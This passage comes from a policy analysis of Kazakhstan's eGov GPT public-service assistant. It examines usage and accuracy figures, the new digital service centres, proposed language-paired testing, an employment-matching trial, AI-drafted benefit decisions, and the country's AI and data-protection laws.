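The last row concerns applications to utility companies. In August, about 3,000 of them had been waiting for more than three months, although the rules allow five working days. Тастанова reported that Madiyev named the water company Almaty Su and the energy company Pavlodarenergo among the worst offenders. eGov GPT could prepare such an application in minutes, but the applicant would still have to wait in the same queue. Bektenov gave the economy ministry two months to move the utilities' procedures online and make the companies meet their deadlines.

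### Uses, users and completed services

In one summary of the August session, the office of Kazakhstan's Prime Minister wrote that citizens had used eGov GPT more than 150,000 times. In another, it wrote that more than 150,000 citizens had used it. The first version is more likely, because Abuova and Pokidaev also reported uses rather than users. If so, the number of users is smaller, since some people will have used the assistant more than once. Even 150,000 people would be only 1.3% of those who use eGov Mobile.

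Birbayeva reported that eGov GPT had delivered more than 20,000 services, or about 13% of the 150,000 uses. This percentage is not a completion rate, because many people may only have asked a question and the two totals may come from different dates. Calculating a completion rate would require the number of people who started an application, which officials have not given.

El.kz quoted Mun as saying that people had consulted eGov AI, the older assistant, more than two million times by the start of April. That is roughly 265,000 consultations a month since its launch, compared with fewer than 40,000 uses a month for eGov GPT in its first four months. The ministry may count the two differently, but people were probably still asking the state's assistants questions far more often than applying for services through them.

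Residents of the Kostanay region in northern Kazakhstan obtained more than 441,000 services through ordinary self-service in the first half of 2026, as Тимофеев (2026) reported in *Госуслуги - без проблем* ("Public Services Without Problems"). By August, eGov GPT had delivered less than a twentieth of that number nationwide.

### The new service centres

The government hopes that more people will encounter eGov GPT in its redesigned Public Service Centres, which it calls AI offices or digital offices. Self-service terminals with the assistant occupy 70% of the floor. Another 20% is an expert zone with consultants, and the remaining 10% is an area where staff teach visitors to use digital services.

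The Shymkent office has no staff behind desks and no ordinary queue, Масалёва (2026) wrote in *Цифровой ЦОН нового формата открылся в Шымкенте* ("A New-Format Digital Service Centre Opens in Shymkent"). Visitors sit in front of large screens and can use fast scanners and a document terminal, where they apply for an identity card or passport in a few minutes. Under the plan Pokidaev described, they will later collect the finished document from a parcel locker, including at weekends.

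In Kostanay, the digital office is on the second floor of an existing centre. Visitors can get a certificate there in about five minutes. The regional governor, Kumar Aksakalov, said that eGov GPT talks with visitors and helps them at each stage from application to result.

The first office opened in Zhezkazgan on 4 June. By 11 August there were three more, in Turkestan, Astana and Satpayev, and the four had served just over 4,000 people. That is a combined average of about 60 people a day since 4 June, though the other three offices opened after that date. Another opened in Shymkent in September.

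On 6 October five offices were operating in four regions, ten more regions were preparing premises, and the government had told the other six to find money and set a date. These figures come from *В Казахстане ЦОНы переводят на новый формат работы* (2026) ("Kazakhstan Is Moving Its Service Centres to a New Format"), in the newspaper *Vremya*. According to Ahn, the ministry counted nine offices on 17 November, with the ninth in Taraz. Тимофеев reported that offices were operating in 12 regions by 7 December. Two of the nine offices, in Zhezkazgan and Satpayev, are in the same region, so the nine covered at most eight regions, and at least four regions opened their first office in the following three weeks.

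Bektenov ordered the centres in all regions to be converted by the end of the year, which could mean every centre or one in each region. Arman Kenzhegaliyev, who heads Government for Citizens, the state corporation that runs the centres, seems to have chosen the easier interpretation. He plans to cover all regional capitals and large cities by the end of the year and only then consider district centres. Even this plan leaves up to eight regions to be converted in the last weeks of December, and six regions still lacked funding in October.

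### Why visits fell by 30%

Officials have described the fall in four ways:

- The Prime Minister's office reported a 30% fall in visits in one summary and in applications to centre operators in the other.
- Тастанова reported that Madiyev spoke of a fall in requests at the centres "over recent years".
- Birbayeva reported a fall in visits in the first half of 2026 compared with the first half of 2025.
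- Pokidaev reported a fall in requests that staff handle directly.

The unit matters because requests to staff could fall by 30% with no drop in visits if people used terminals in the centre instead of going to an operator. The period matters just as much, since a 30% fall in one year is much faster than the same fall over several years.

Officials attribute the fall to popular services moving online, including first registration of vehicles, cadastral passports, address registration and digital signatures. This is plausible, and eGov GPT can have contributed very little. Counters in the Kostanay region accepted about 176,000 applications, apparently in the first half of 2026. If the region followed the national trend, that was about 75,000 fewer than a year earlier, a fall nearly four times the number of services eGov GPT had delivered nationwide by August. The new offices cannot have contributed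 much either, because the first one opened less than four weeks before the half-year ended.

Some of the decline in visits was involuntary. Since 13 April, labour migrants have had to apply for work permits online because the centres no longer accept these applications, according to eGov.kz's *Portal's news* (2026). The resulting drop in visits is therefore not evidence that migrants find the online service easier.

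### Staff and people who need a person

The government has not said how many counter staff will keep their jobs, as Pokidaev noted. Тимофеев wrote that the new format distributes the work of the centres' specialists more sensibly, which could mean more time for difficult cases or fewer specialists. The share of floor space is a poor guide to staffing because consultants who walk between terminals don't need desks. The number of consultants per visitor would be a better measure, but officials have not given it.

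People who struggle with a terminal can go to the training zone or ask a consultant, which should be enough for someone who has simply never used one. A blind visitor, or someone who cannot type and whose speech the software does not recognise, needs a member of staff to complete the whole application for them. Officials have described the consultants' role only in general terms, so it is unclear whether they will do this.

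Some visitors who are able to use a terminal will not want to. Visitors can speak to eGov GPT, and the offices are open spaces with large screens, so a woman who needs a document for her divorce may not want to explain this where strangers can hear. In Kostanay she can probably go to an ordinary counter in the same building. The ministry has not said whether every converted centre will keep such a counter, or whether visitors will have a right to be served by a person.

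The new offices are opening first in the large cities, which may also disadvantage rural residents. In November Bektenov complained that some villages have a main internet line but no local network, so people there cannot connect their homes. These residents depend on service centres more than anyone. The delay may suit those who prefer to be served at a counter, provided the government keeps the old district centres properly staffed in the meantime.

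The ministry could learn a good deal by counting how many visitors at each office finish alone, how many need help and how many leave without what they came for. It should count those who need help separately from those who finish alone. If a consultant presses the buttons and the terminal records a self-service transaction, the figures will make the new format look easier than it is.

### The instruction on separate agents

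The government also wants its agencies to send citizens to one assistant. According to Ahn's article, it has told central bodies to connect their citizen-facing AI agents to eGov GPT or stop building them. This is the only known account of the instruction. No official text appears to be public, so the date, exact wording and any penalty are unknown.

An earlier order suggests the reasoning behind the rule on agents. In autumn 2025 the government's digital headquarters banned agencies from developing separate mobile apps and told them to put their services on eGov and the messenger Aitu instead. The Prime Minister's office said the order was meant to give citizens a convenient and secure digital environment. The rule on agents, as Ahn described it, is milder because agencies may still build agents if they connect them.

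The rule means citizens do not have to know which ministry's agent to ask. But a ministry with a good agent may have to wait until NITEC has time to connect it, and NITEC added only five services to eGov GPT between August and late November. The rule also seems to leave out regional and city governments, since Ahn mentions only central bodies. A city could then build its own assistant for parking or kindergartens, and residents would again have to choose between several assistants.

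### The plan for 50 agents

The ministry originally planned to have 50 agents by the end of 2026, which were forecast to help about 7 million citizens, according to Astana Hub. The ministry had looked for the procedures that take up most of people's time and planned to have the agents handle them.

By August the number had been reached, at least nominally. Mun, by then general director of Q.AI, said more than 50 agents were running on the National AI Platform and 308 were in development across the country, *Kazakhstanskaya Pravda* reported in *Искусственный интеллект становится частью государственных услуг* (2026) ("Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming Part of Public Services"). The 308 include agents for officials as well as citizens, and the 50 probably do too.

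The platform had 20,000 users, and Mun said the number was growing by about 20% a month. At that rate it would have a little over 40,000 at the end of 2026 and would not reach 7 million until 2029. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 7 million was a forecast of people helped, and citizens may use an agent through another app without counting as users of the platform. One legal agent, Qazaq Law, had already given more than 130,000 consultations. Officials have published no figure for checking the forecast.

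Mun's list of AI services also includes a tool that reads gas meters for more than 250,000 customers a month. It only recognises digits in a picture, so it would not count as an agent under the usual definition. A total of 50 or 308 agents therefore depends a good deal on what the ministry calls an agent.

### Aitu and the banks

eGov GPT is now available in Aitu, the domestic messenger. About 7 million people have registered there, but only 1.3 million use it in a month and about 350,000 on a given day. Using Aitu does not count against a customer's mobile data allowance, which helps people on cheap plans. Bektenov told the November session that work on the app was going too slowly.

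Banking apps would probably reach more people. Konyashkin said the government had already put some public services into banking and other mobile apps because citizens use them regularly. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Need to focus on optimising business processes*, the head of Kaspi.kz, which runs one of the country's most popular banking apps, reported on such services at an earlier government session. But these are ordinary digital services, and no bank is known to offer eGov GPT itself.

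The government is also bringing banking into its own apps. Madiyev said in August that entrepreneurs would soon be able to get a corporate Visa card in eGov Business without visiting a bank. The app would display the card's details but would not store or have access to them, since the bank and Visa are responsible for that. eGov Business has been downloaded 135,000 times and has about 35,000 monthly users.

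If a bank adds eGov GPT to its app, the ministry will have to decide who can read the conversations. A bank that could see them might learn that a customer had lost a job or applied for a disability benefit, and it could use that when the customer next asked for a loan. To prevent this, the bank could follow the Visa card arrangement and display the chat while NITEC's servers process it, so that the text never reaches the bank's systems.

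## How accurate the assistant is

The government has not published an accuracy figure for eGov GPT, but it has published several for eGov AI, the older assistant that answers questions in the state's mobile app. The latest are 84% for a Kazakh version and 86% for a general version. Both figures measure how often eGov AI answers correctly, so they are weak evidence about eGov GPT, which also prepares applications.

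### The published scores

Mun told Astana Hub that the ministry's first agent for public services was 75% accurate. Developers were retraining it at the time on the hundreds of questions that staff at Public Service Centres sent in each day. The article has no date, but it uses the ministry's old name, which suggests 2025.

NITEC gave more detail at an online ITU seminar in December 2025. Its slides contain six figures, which the table lists alongside Mun's.

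| Accuracy | Product | Stage or date | Method | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | "First AI agent" for public services | Probably 2025 | Questions from service centre staff | "Hundreds" a day, no total |
| 48.2% | eGov AI | Initial level | Not given | Not given |
| 71.7% | eGov AI | Second wave of tests | Not given | Not given |
| 75.3% | eGov AI | Third wave of tests | Not given | Not given |
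| 86% | eGov AI, general version | By December 2025 | Manual testing by staff | Not given |
| 84% | eGov AI in Kazakh | By December 2025 | Manual testing by staff | 2,475 |
| 60% | Tax Helper, a separate agent | By December 2025 | Not given | 1,196 user reviews |

Mun's 75% is very likely the 75.3% from the third wave, so it isn't separate evidence of the assistant's accuracy. The slides don't include a score for the version of eGov AI inside ChatGPT.

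All of these figures come from the people who built or commissioned the assistants. The seminar's programme lists two NITEC managers as the speakers. NITEC also gave technical support to the whole series, according to the ITU's *Essential components of a functional, citizen-centric digital government*. There is no sign that the ITU checked the figures.

According to the slides, staff of "НАО", a Russian abbreviation for a non-profit joint-stock company, did the manual tests. This almost certainly means Government for Citizens, which runs the service centres. Its staff answer such questions as part of their job, so they should be good judges of the replies.

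The rise from 75% to 86% is harder to interpret. The share of wrong answers fell from 52% to 28% between the first and second figures, then only to 25% in the third wave, before dropping to 14%. NITEC may have improved the assistant a good deal, perhaps by changing its language model. But the 86% is the only figure for the general version that the slides describe as manual testing, so part of the rise may come from a different way of scoring.

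### What counts as a correct answer

The slides do not define accuracy, and the definition can change a score by ten percentage points. For example, if 760 of 1,000 answers are right and complete, 100 are right but leave out a required document, and 140 are wrong, the assistant would score 76% if the incomplete answers are marked wrong and 86% if they are marked right.

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, answers questions from official guidance. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard of published guidance, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Many of the answers they marked inaccurate covered only part of the question. Under this strict definition, GOV.UK Chat's score rose from 76% to 90%, but it cannot be compared with eGov AI's 86% without knowing how the Kazakh staff marked incomplete answers.

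An assistant can also raise its accuracy score by declining difficult questions, if declined questions aren't counted. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If its 90% accuracy covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). The slides do not show whether eGov AI declined any questions or how staff marked them if it did.

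### The margin on 84%

An accuracy of 84% on 2,475 questions means about 2,079 correct answers. Another 2,475 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. The usual formula for the 95% margin (the range that chance alone would rarely exceed) gives:

1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 2,475) ≈ 0.014

The score therefore has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, giving a range of 82.6% to 85.4%. This is a good result for a test of this kind, and most government chatbots publish far less about their accuracy in any single language.

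The formula applies only if the questions are independent, but errors about public services tend to cluster. If the assistant has an outdated rule on registering a car, it will get nearly every question on that service wrong. Suppose the staff asked 25 questions about each of 99 services, and the results for questions on the same service had a correlation of 0.1. The margin would then be about 2.7 points instead of 1.4.

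The assistant scored two points lower in Kazakh (84% against 86%), but judging whether that gap is real would require the number of questions behind the 86%. With 300 questions, the margin of error on the gap would be 4.2 points, so the difference could easily be chance. With 2,475, the margin would be 2.0 points, which makes the result borderline. Rounding adds to the doubt, because the unrounded gap could be anywhere from about one to three points.

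A larger sample would not settle the matter, because the two groups of questions may have differed in difficulty. Ahn also notes that the slides don't list a language for the general version. Staff probably tested it mostly in Russian, since the Kazakh version has its own slide, but they may have mixed the two languages.

Retraining could have biased both scores. Mun said that developers used the staff's questions to improve the agent. If some of those questions were in the final test, the score overstates the assistant's accuracy on new questions. For example, if half of the 2,475 questions were old ones and the assistant now answered 98% of those correctly, it would need to answer only 70% of the new ones correctly to reach 84% overall. But staff who are looking for weak points ask harder questions than most citizens do, which would make the score too low. It is unclear which effect was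 larger.

According to the slides, NITEC had sent notifications to more than 700,000 app users to widen the trial of eGov AI. Those users' questions would be a much better sample of what people want to know, but NITEC has not published how well the assistant answered them.

Accuracy may vary widely with the subject. Tax Helper, which explains tax law, scored 60%, 24 points below the Kazakh version of eGov AI. Kazakhstan had just adopted a new tax code, so hardly any existing text explained the rules the agent had to deal with. Its score may also be based on users' reviews instead of expert marking, and people with a complaint are often the ones who write reviews. Even so, the gap is too large for sampling error to explain. If the ministry connects specialist agents like this one to eGov GPT, an average score for the whole assistant could hide a very weak agent.

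### What a citizen needs to know

Тастанова reported that Madiyev promised eGov GPT would take a request from the choice of service through to a result. A test of answers covers at most the first part of this promise, and there is no reliable way to convert between scores for answers and scores for completed applications. Errors can build up over the steps of an application, but an assistant that explains a rule badly may still fill in the form correctly from government records.

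Five measures would cover the promise and the ways it can go wrong.

| Measure | What testers count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Right service | The assistant picks the service the person needs, or correctly replies that it doesn't offer it | All requests |
| Right form | Every field is correct and nothing required is missing | Applications it prepared |
| Completed outcome | The person gets a decision on a correct application by the legal deadline | People who asked for a service it offers |
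| Harmful error | A mistake costs someone money, a benefit, a place or their privacy | All requests |
| Timely handover | A member of staff takes over before the mistake does damage, and can see the conversation | Requests that needed a person |

The last column matters as much as the others. If testers counted completed outcomes only among submitted applications, they would leave out everyone who gave up halfway, and an assistant could look better by causing the people it served worst to give up.

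A measure of completed outcomes has to include justified refusals, such as when a school is full. It should also include delays, even when another agency causes them, because the applicant is waiting either way. The ministry could report the cause separately.

Birbayeva's figure of more than 20,000 services delivered is the closest thing so far to a measure of the assistant's accuracy, but the number of attempts is unknown, and some of the services delivered may have been the wrong ones.

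Harmful errors should be counted separately because an average gives every mistake the same weight. For example, one version of the assistant might make 50 errors in 1,000 requests, all of which people notice and correct within a minute. Another might make only 20, but ten of those each cause a child to lose a place in kindergarten. Most parents would prefer the first version, even though it is 95% accurate and the second is 98% accurate.

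Testers have to count unnecessary handovers to a consultant as well as missed ones, because an assistant that handed everyone over would never miss a case that needed it. Users do want the option of talking to a person. Some people in the GOV.UK Chat pilots asked for an adviser who could see their personal information, which the service could not yet provide.

### Ahn's proposed test

On 30 November 2026, Ahn put forward the most detailed public proposal for testing eGov GPT. His reason was partly commercial and diplomatic. Kazakhstan already gives other governments parts of its e-government system, and he expects any government considering eGov GPT to ask how well it works in the languages people actually use. Rankings and usage counts don't measure this. His example is someone who mixes Kazakh and Russian when asking to replace a lost identity card.

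In Ahn's design, native speakers write the same realistic scenarios in Kazakh and Russian for every service the assistant handles. Several testers put each scenario to the assistant, once by typing and once by speaking. They use dedicated accounts, both in the mobile app and at terminals in several of the new offices. Requests that mix the two languages form a separate group with its own results. Testers check against official procedures whether the assistant routes and guides the person correctly and whether it calls a consultant when it should. Ahn also wants the test to follow each request to its outcome and the ministry to publish the results.

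The most valuable part is the pairing. When the same scenario appears in both languages, differences in difficulty between two sets of questions can no longer distort the comparison. An invented example with 500 pairs shows the gain:

| | Succeeds in Kazakh | Fails in Kazakh | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds in Russian** | 375 | 50 | 425 |
| **Fails in Russian** | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| **Total** | 400 | 100 | 500 |

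The assistant succeeds 85% of the time in Russian and 80% in Kazakh, a gap of five points. Only the 75 scenarios that succeeded in one language and failed in the other (15% of the total) affect the gap. Of these, 50 favoured Russian and 25 favoured Kazakh, a difference of 25. The margin is:

1.96 × √(75 − 25² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 ≈ 0.034

The true gap therefore probably lies between 1.6 and 8.4 points. That is enough to conclude that Kazakh speakers get worse service, but not to tell whether it is slightly or seriously worse. If the testers had used a separate set of 500 scenarios for each language and found the same success rates, the margin of error would have been 4.7 points, and the gap would only just have been statistically significant. They would have needed about 975 scenarios in each language to match the precision of 500 pairs.

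Detecting a smaller gap takes a larger test. If the real difference is two points, like the one between eGov AI's two scores, and 15% of pairs still disagree, it would take about 1,440 pairs to bring the margin down to two points. Using three testers for each scenario is useful for checking whether the assistant treats the same person's request the same way every time, but it doesn't replace a larger test because it doesn't increase the number of scenarios beyond 500.

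### What the test would cost

Ahn's article does not include a budget, but the main cost would be staff time. Suppose the ministry commissions 500 scenarios in two languages and another 200 in mixed speech. Writing and checking these 1,200 texts takes 600 hours at half an hour each. Three testers then each type and speak every text, which gives 7,200 attempts. If each attempt takes 15 minutes, including marking, the testing takes 1,800 hours. The total is 2,400 hours, or four weeks of work for 15 people.

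The state easily has the resources to do this. The service centres had enough staff to send the first agent hundreds of questions a day, and at 300 attempts a day they would finish in 24 working days. In its first pilot, the Government Digital Service had 99 people carry out five timed tasks each and scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. It also uses automated tools to mark answers. NITEC could automate simple checks, such as whether the assistant chose the right service, and keep its experts for the rest.

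Preparing the accounts is a less obvious cost. Each dedicated account needs an invented person with an address, and perhaps children and a car, in a copy of the government's systems. Otherwise, a tester who completes a school transfer would send a real school an application for a child who doesn't exist. This preparation may well be the most expensive part of the test, unless NITEC already has such a copy for its own development work, in which case it is cheap.

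The ministry would also have to repeat the test, because it can change the language model behind eGov GPT at any time. It could run a smaller set of perhaps 200 scenarios before each major change, and the full test once a year. Developers should not see the scenarios in advance, or they could tune the assistant to them and raise the score without improving its answers to other questions.

### What the test would miss

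The dedicated test accounts use invented people with tidy records. An assistant could do very well on these accounts and still fail many real applicants whose records list an old address or omit a child.

Testers also know what they are supposed to be asking for. A native speaker who writes a scenario about a lost identity card will usually mention the card, while a frightened pensioner might begin with the theft of her bag. Some scenarios should therefore come from real conversations, with names and numbers removed.

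Ahn's scenarios cover only the services that eGov GPT handles, so they would not show whether it steers people with other requests to the nearest service on its list. Adding 100 requests that it should decline would fix this with little extra work.

Five hundred scenarios are also too few to judge individual services. eGov GPT offered 55 services in late November, so each would get about nine scenarios. Even if the assistant passed all nine for a service, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 28%. Rare harm is even harder to detect. If none of the 500 scenarios led to a harmful error, the real rate could still be about 0.6%, which would affect about 120 people across 20,000 delivered services.

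Judging the assistant's answers against official procedures is sensible, because testers need a standard that does not depend on their own opinions. But any faults in the procedures become faults in the test. Where a rule is ambiguous, two offices may apply it differently, and the testers would have to choose one reading. The assistant could also follow the procedure perfectly and leave someone without what they needed, for example by helping a parent apply to a school when the child needed a place in a special class.

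The ministry could fill many of these gaps by also checking a random sample of real requests. If it checked 400 a month and found a success rate of 90%, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Staff would compare each conversation with the application and the agency's decision, then ask the person whether the matter was settled. This would be the best evidence of whether citizens get the help they need, although it raises privacy questions that invented accounts avoid, and people who gave up early may not reply.

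### Independent trials and complaints

Nobody outside the government seems to have published a trial of eGov GPT, and there are no known public complaints about its answers. The lack of complaints is only weak evidence that it works well, because few people had used it by August, and someone who ends up with the wrong service may blame herself or the agency rather than the assistant.

People did complain loudly that month about eGov 3.0, the rebuilt portal. They objected to its small type, poor contrast, unfamiliar layout and hard-to-find services, according to Наша Газета's *Не думал, что будут хвалить старый eGov* (2026) ("I Didn't Think They Would Praise the Old eGov"). Konyashkin joked that he had not expected people to praise the old portal once the new one was out. He said the ministry was reading social media comments and would take them into account.

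These complaints are about the website and don't bear directly on the assistant's accuracy, but they are relevant to how it should be tested. Konyashkin said the ministry had based the new design on research and focus groups, yet many users still found it worse. Tests with participants chosen by the developer can miss problems that the public notices within days, which is a reason to let outsiders run at least part of any test of eGov GPT.

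The same article reports that eGov GPT users will "in future" be able to describe their situation and have the assistant find the service, request the data and help with the application. Madiyev had presented all this as already working one day earlier. The newspaper may have meant services not yet added, or the assistant may have completed fewer of the steps for its first 50 services than Madiyev implied. A published count of how many of those 50 it can take from request to decision would settle the question without a test.

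## Automated decisions on jobs and benefits, and the law

Ministers reporting on eGov GPT on 11 August 2026 also described two systems whose mistakes could do more harm. One matches unemployed people with vacancies. The other finds families who may qualify for social assistance and drafts the decision on their payment.

### What an error costs

eGov GPT suggests services and prepares applications. The employment system suggests jobs, and the social-assistance system is meant to propose decisions about people.

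| What the software does | Typical error | What it costs | Who can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a service | It names the wrong procedure | A few minutes | The person, on reading the answer |
| Prepares an application | It enters the wrong child or address | Days or weeks until a refusal | The applicant before signing, then the agency |
| Proposes a decision | It drafts a refusal for a family that qualifies | Money, every month until someone reverses it | The official, then the family if it knows the rules |

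The same error rate can do much more harm in some uses than in others. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software is wrong for 50 of every 1,000 people, whatever its role. If a wrong suggestion wastes ten minutes, the 50 people lose a total of about eight hours. If a wrong application takes two weeks to come back, each of them waits two weeks for nothing. If a wrong draft decision costs each family 40,000 tenge a month for four months, the 50 families lose 8 million tenge, or about $17,000. An accuracy of 95% may be acceptable in a chatbot, but it is far too low for draft benefit decisions unless officials catch most of the errors.

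A job suggestion is harmless as long as the person can ignore it. But if an employment office treated silence as a refusal to work and stopped a payment, a bad match would do as much harm as a bad benefits decision. Officials are not known to have said how they will treat people who don't respond.

### The employment trial in Pavlodar

The Digital Employment Service compares the state's records of a person's occupation, qualifications and skills with employers' requirements. Pokidaev reported that when it finds a match, the person gets an offer through eGov, Enbek.kz (the state job site) or a text message. The service can also recommend a training course, or a move if the vacancy is in another region.

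The first trial took place in July in the Pavlodar region, in the north-east. Potential jobseekers received 39,000 messages, and the labour minister, Askarbek Yertayev, said that 962 recipients later found work:

962 ÷ 39,000 ≈ 2.5%

Some of these people would have found work without a message, and only a comparison with similar people who received none could show how many. If 1.5% of that comparison group found work in the same weeks, about 585 of the 39,000 would have found a job without the service, and the service would have added about 377. At 2.5%, it would have added nothing. The government has published no such comparison, so the trial provides no evidence of whether the service works.

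Even the 2.5% is uncertain. It is a share of messages, so if everyone received two, about 5% of people found work. Yertayev also reported the figure at most six weeks after recipients got the messages, and some may have found a job later.

The planned expansion offers an easy way to measure the effect. The service was due to start in the Mangystau region in September and in every region by the end of the year. In each new region, the ministry could choose half of the eligible people at random, message them at once and message the rest two months later. With 19,500 people in each half, and about 2.5% of them finding work, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.3 percentage points:

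1.96 × √(2 × 0.025 × 0.975 ÷ 19,500) ≈ 0.003

The test would clearly detect an effect of one point, but an effect of 0.2 points could be chance. It would not show whether the jobs added to total employment, because a recipient may take a vacancy that another jobseeker would have filled. Comparing total employment in regions that start early with those that start late would give some idea of this, though a less precise one.

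### From the Digital Family Card to draft decisions

The social-assistance system extends the Digital Family Card, the household profile that the state has used since 2022 to find people who may qualify for support. Software compares the card's records, which come from more than 30 databases, with the rules for each benefit. According to the government's April review, a family that gets a text message about a benefit only has to reply "Yes" to receive a voucher in its "Social Wallet", a digital account for state support.

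One outdated record can change the result. Suppose a benefit goes to families with less than 50,000 tenge a month per person. The records show a family of five with 300,000 tenge, or 60,000 each, so it gets no message. But 100,000 tenge of that is the wage from a job the father lost in spring, so the family has only 40,000 each and qualifies.

Using more databases makes such gaps more likely. If each of 30 databases had the right record for 99.5% of families, and the errors were independent, about 86% of families would have correct records in all 30. Most errors wouldn't affect a benefit, but an outdated wage figure or a child missing from the records could.

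Errors against families are also harder to find than errors in their favour. An auditor who checks payments will find people who received money they weren't entitled to, but a family that received nothing is not in the payment records and may not know the benefit exists.

Under the plan Pokidaev described, from October AI would look for likely recipients in advance. Citizens would submit a single application, and the system would collect the information and draft a decision on the payment. The local government body would still make the final decision. It is unclear whether the system started in October as planned.

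AI was already part of some decisions by then. In its account of the August session, the office of the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan gave three figures:

| Use of AI | Cases |
|---|---|
| Assessing housing and living conditions for targeted social assistance | 99,000 |
| Establishing disability | 151,000 |
| Providing public services automatically | 12,000 |

These add up to 262,000 cases, about 13 times the number of services that eGov GPT had delivered by late August. Marabai's sponsored article also describes "robotic processing of mass social applications" as already under way. The assistant that citizens talk to is therefore probably not the most consequential use of AI in Kazakhstan's public services.

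The official account omits the period these figures cover and what the software did. In a disability case, the software might have checked that the file was complete, or it might have proposed the outcome. The 151,000 cases are little cause for concern if it only checked files, but if it proposed outcomes, the government should publish how often doctors and officials disagreed with it.

### The laws and their dates

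Kazakhstan's main law on such systems is *On Artificial Intelligence* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025), which President Tokayev signed on 17 November 2025. It took effect on 18 January 2026 (EY, *Law on Artificial Intelligence Kazakhstan*, 2025). The lawyers Khamidullina and Greshnikov describe it as the first specialised AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia (*Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, 2026). A companion law of the same date, *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025), added rules on automated processing to the law on personal data.

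The Digital Code, signed on 9 January 2026, took effect six months after its publication. Astana Hub (2026) gave the effective date as 10 July, and the advisory firm Moore gave 12 July. If the code conflicts with another law on digital matters, the code prevails.

Voters adopted the new constitution on 15 March 2026, and Kazakhstan Today's *President* (2026) reported two days later that Tokayev had signed it. The government's April review described this as the first time a country had secured digital rights at the highest legal level, but Portugal's constitution has had an article on computerised personal data since 1976. The new text is also narrower than the government's description suggests. Article 21 protects personal data and private communications, "including through the use of digital technologies", in the translation published as Constitute's *Kazakhstan 2026* (2026). The chapter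 on rights does not entitle people to an explanation of an automated decision or to a review by a human.

The constitution's traditional rights may help a family more. Article 12 guarantees judicial protection, and Article 41 bars any law from restricting it. Article 31 guarantees social security on grounds such as age, illness and disability.

| Subject | Where | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | AI law, Articles 7 and 21 | Users must know that a service involves AI, and what its limits are |
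| Risk classes | AI law, Articles 17 and 18 | The owner rates the system's risk and reviews it at least once a year |
| Automated decisions | Law on personal data, Article 19-1 | Processing that changes a person's rights needs consent or a basis in law |
| Human review | Digital Code, Article 43 | A person can ask a specialist to review a fully automated decision |
| Liability | AI law, Articles 8, 24 and 30 | Everyone involved answers according to their role, under other laws |
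| National AI Platform | AI law, Articles 14, 25 and 26 | An operator runs a controlled place to develop, train and try out AI |

Developing software on the platform does not by itself make the platform's operator responsible for a benefit decision made with that software. Article 25 describes an environment for time-limited trials. The operator must anonymize personal data before using it there, unless the data's owner has already done so. The Digital Code limits a government system's trial operation to one year. It requires developers to document the trial and correct the defects they find, but not to publish the results.

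### Disclosure and risk classes

The AI law gives most of its rights to "users", whom it defines as people who use an AI system for a particular task. A parent who asks eGov GPT to prepare an application is clearly a user. When software drafts a benefit decision, the official who opens the draft fits the definition, but the family the decision affects may not. But Article 7 gives rights to a user "in relation to whom decisions are made", which suggests that the law's drafters had the affected person in mind. A court could therefore treat the family as a user, though the wording does not guarantee it.

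Users can also refuse to deal with an AI system unless a law requires them to. This gives visitors to the new service centres some basis for asking to speak to a person, although the AI law does not require a centre to keep an ordinary counter. Under the Digital Code, people who cannot identify themselves digitally may still receive state services by identifying themselves another way.

The risk classes suit a power station better than a benefits office, because the owner rates a system by what could happen if it were disrupted or stopped. A medium-risk failure could cause financial loss or moral harm. A high-risk failure could cause an emergency or serious damage to the economy, infrastructure or people's lives. On a literal reading, wrongly rejecting 5% of families would not count as a disruption if the software kept running.

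The benefit system would most likely be rated medium risk, though no official rating appears to be public. The rating affects whether anyone outside will examine the system, because the AI law requires an audit only if an owner wants a high-risk system included on a public list of trusted systems. The Digital Code also provides for independent quality audits, but only if the owner requests them.

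A separate scale rates systems by autonomy. A low-autonomy system only makes recommendations, and a person always makes the final choice. A medium-autonomy system makes decisions that people can correct or cancel, while a high-autonomy system makes decisions that they cannot. Software that drafts decisions for local officials formally has low autonomy, but if the officials approved every draft without reading it, the same software would in practice have medium autonomy.

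Article 17 of the law may also affect the Digital Family Card. It bans systems that classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or by known or predicted personal characteristics, except where other laws allow it. Read broadly, the ban could cover a household profile based on income, children and housing. The card is probably lawful if legislation on social benefits authorises the profile, but the exception would not automatically cover new data or new uses.

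### When a decision counts as automated

The strongest protections apply only to fully automated decisions, which Article 43 of the Digital Code defines as those made "without human involvement in assessing the circumstances or approving the result". A person subject to one can find out that an algorithm was used, receive an explanation of the main factors and ask for a specialist to review the decision. These rights also depend on procedures in other legislation, so the article may be of little use until those procedures exist.

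The law on personal data has a similar limit. Article 19-1 bans automated processing that creates, changes or ends a person's rights, unless the person consents or a law permits it. The data's owner or operator must explain the processing and its consequences, let the person object, and answer any objection within three working days. But the companion law defines automated processing as processing without the participation of the owner, the operator or a third party.

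An official's signature may therefore be enough to remove these protections, even if the official did not assess the facts. This is the natural reading of Article 43, but a family's lawyer could argue that a decision is fully automated if a human was missing from either step. The "or" in the definition leaves some room for this argument.

A family has a right to a specialist's review if software decides alone, but perhaps not if an official clicks "approve" without reading the software's draft. The family could then get neither human judgement nor the safeguards meant to replace it. The EU's highest court ruled in a similar case in December 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Kazakhstan's courts don't have to follow that ruling, but the government could write the same principle into its rules.

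### A family wrongly left out

The family whose father lost his job could miss its benefit in two quite different ways.

If the card still shows his old wage and never selects the family, no text message arrives, no official sees the case, and there is no document to appeal against. This looks fully automated, since nobody assessed or approved anything. But the family would have to persuade a court that a missing text message is a decision, and it probably isn't one as long as they can still apply in the ordinary way. Applying is the practical remedy, though the family may never recover money they lost before they applied.

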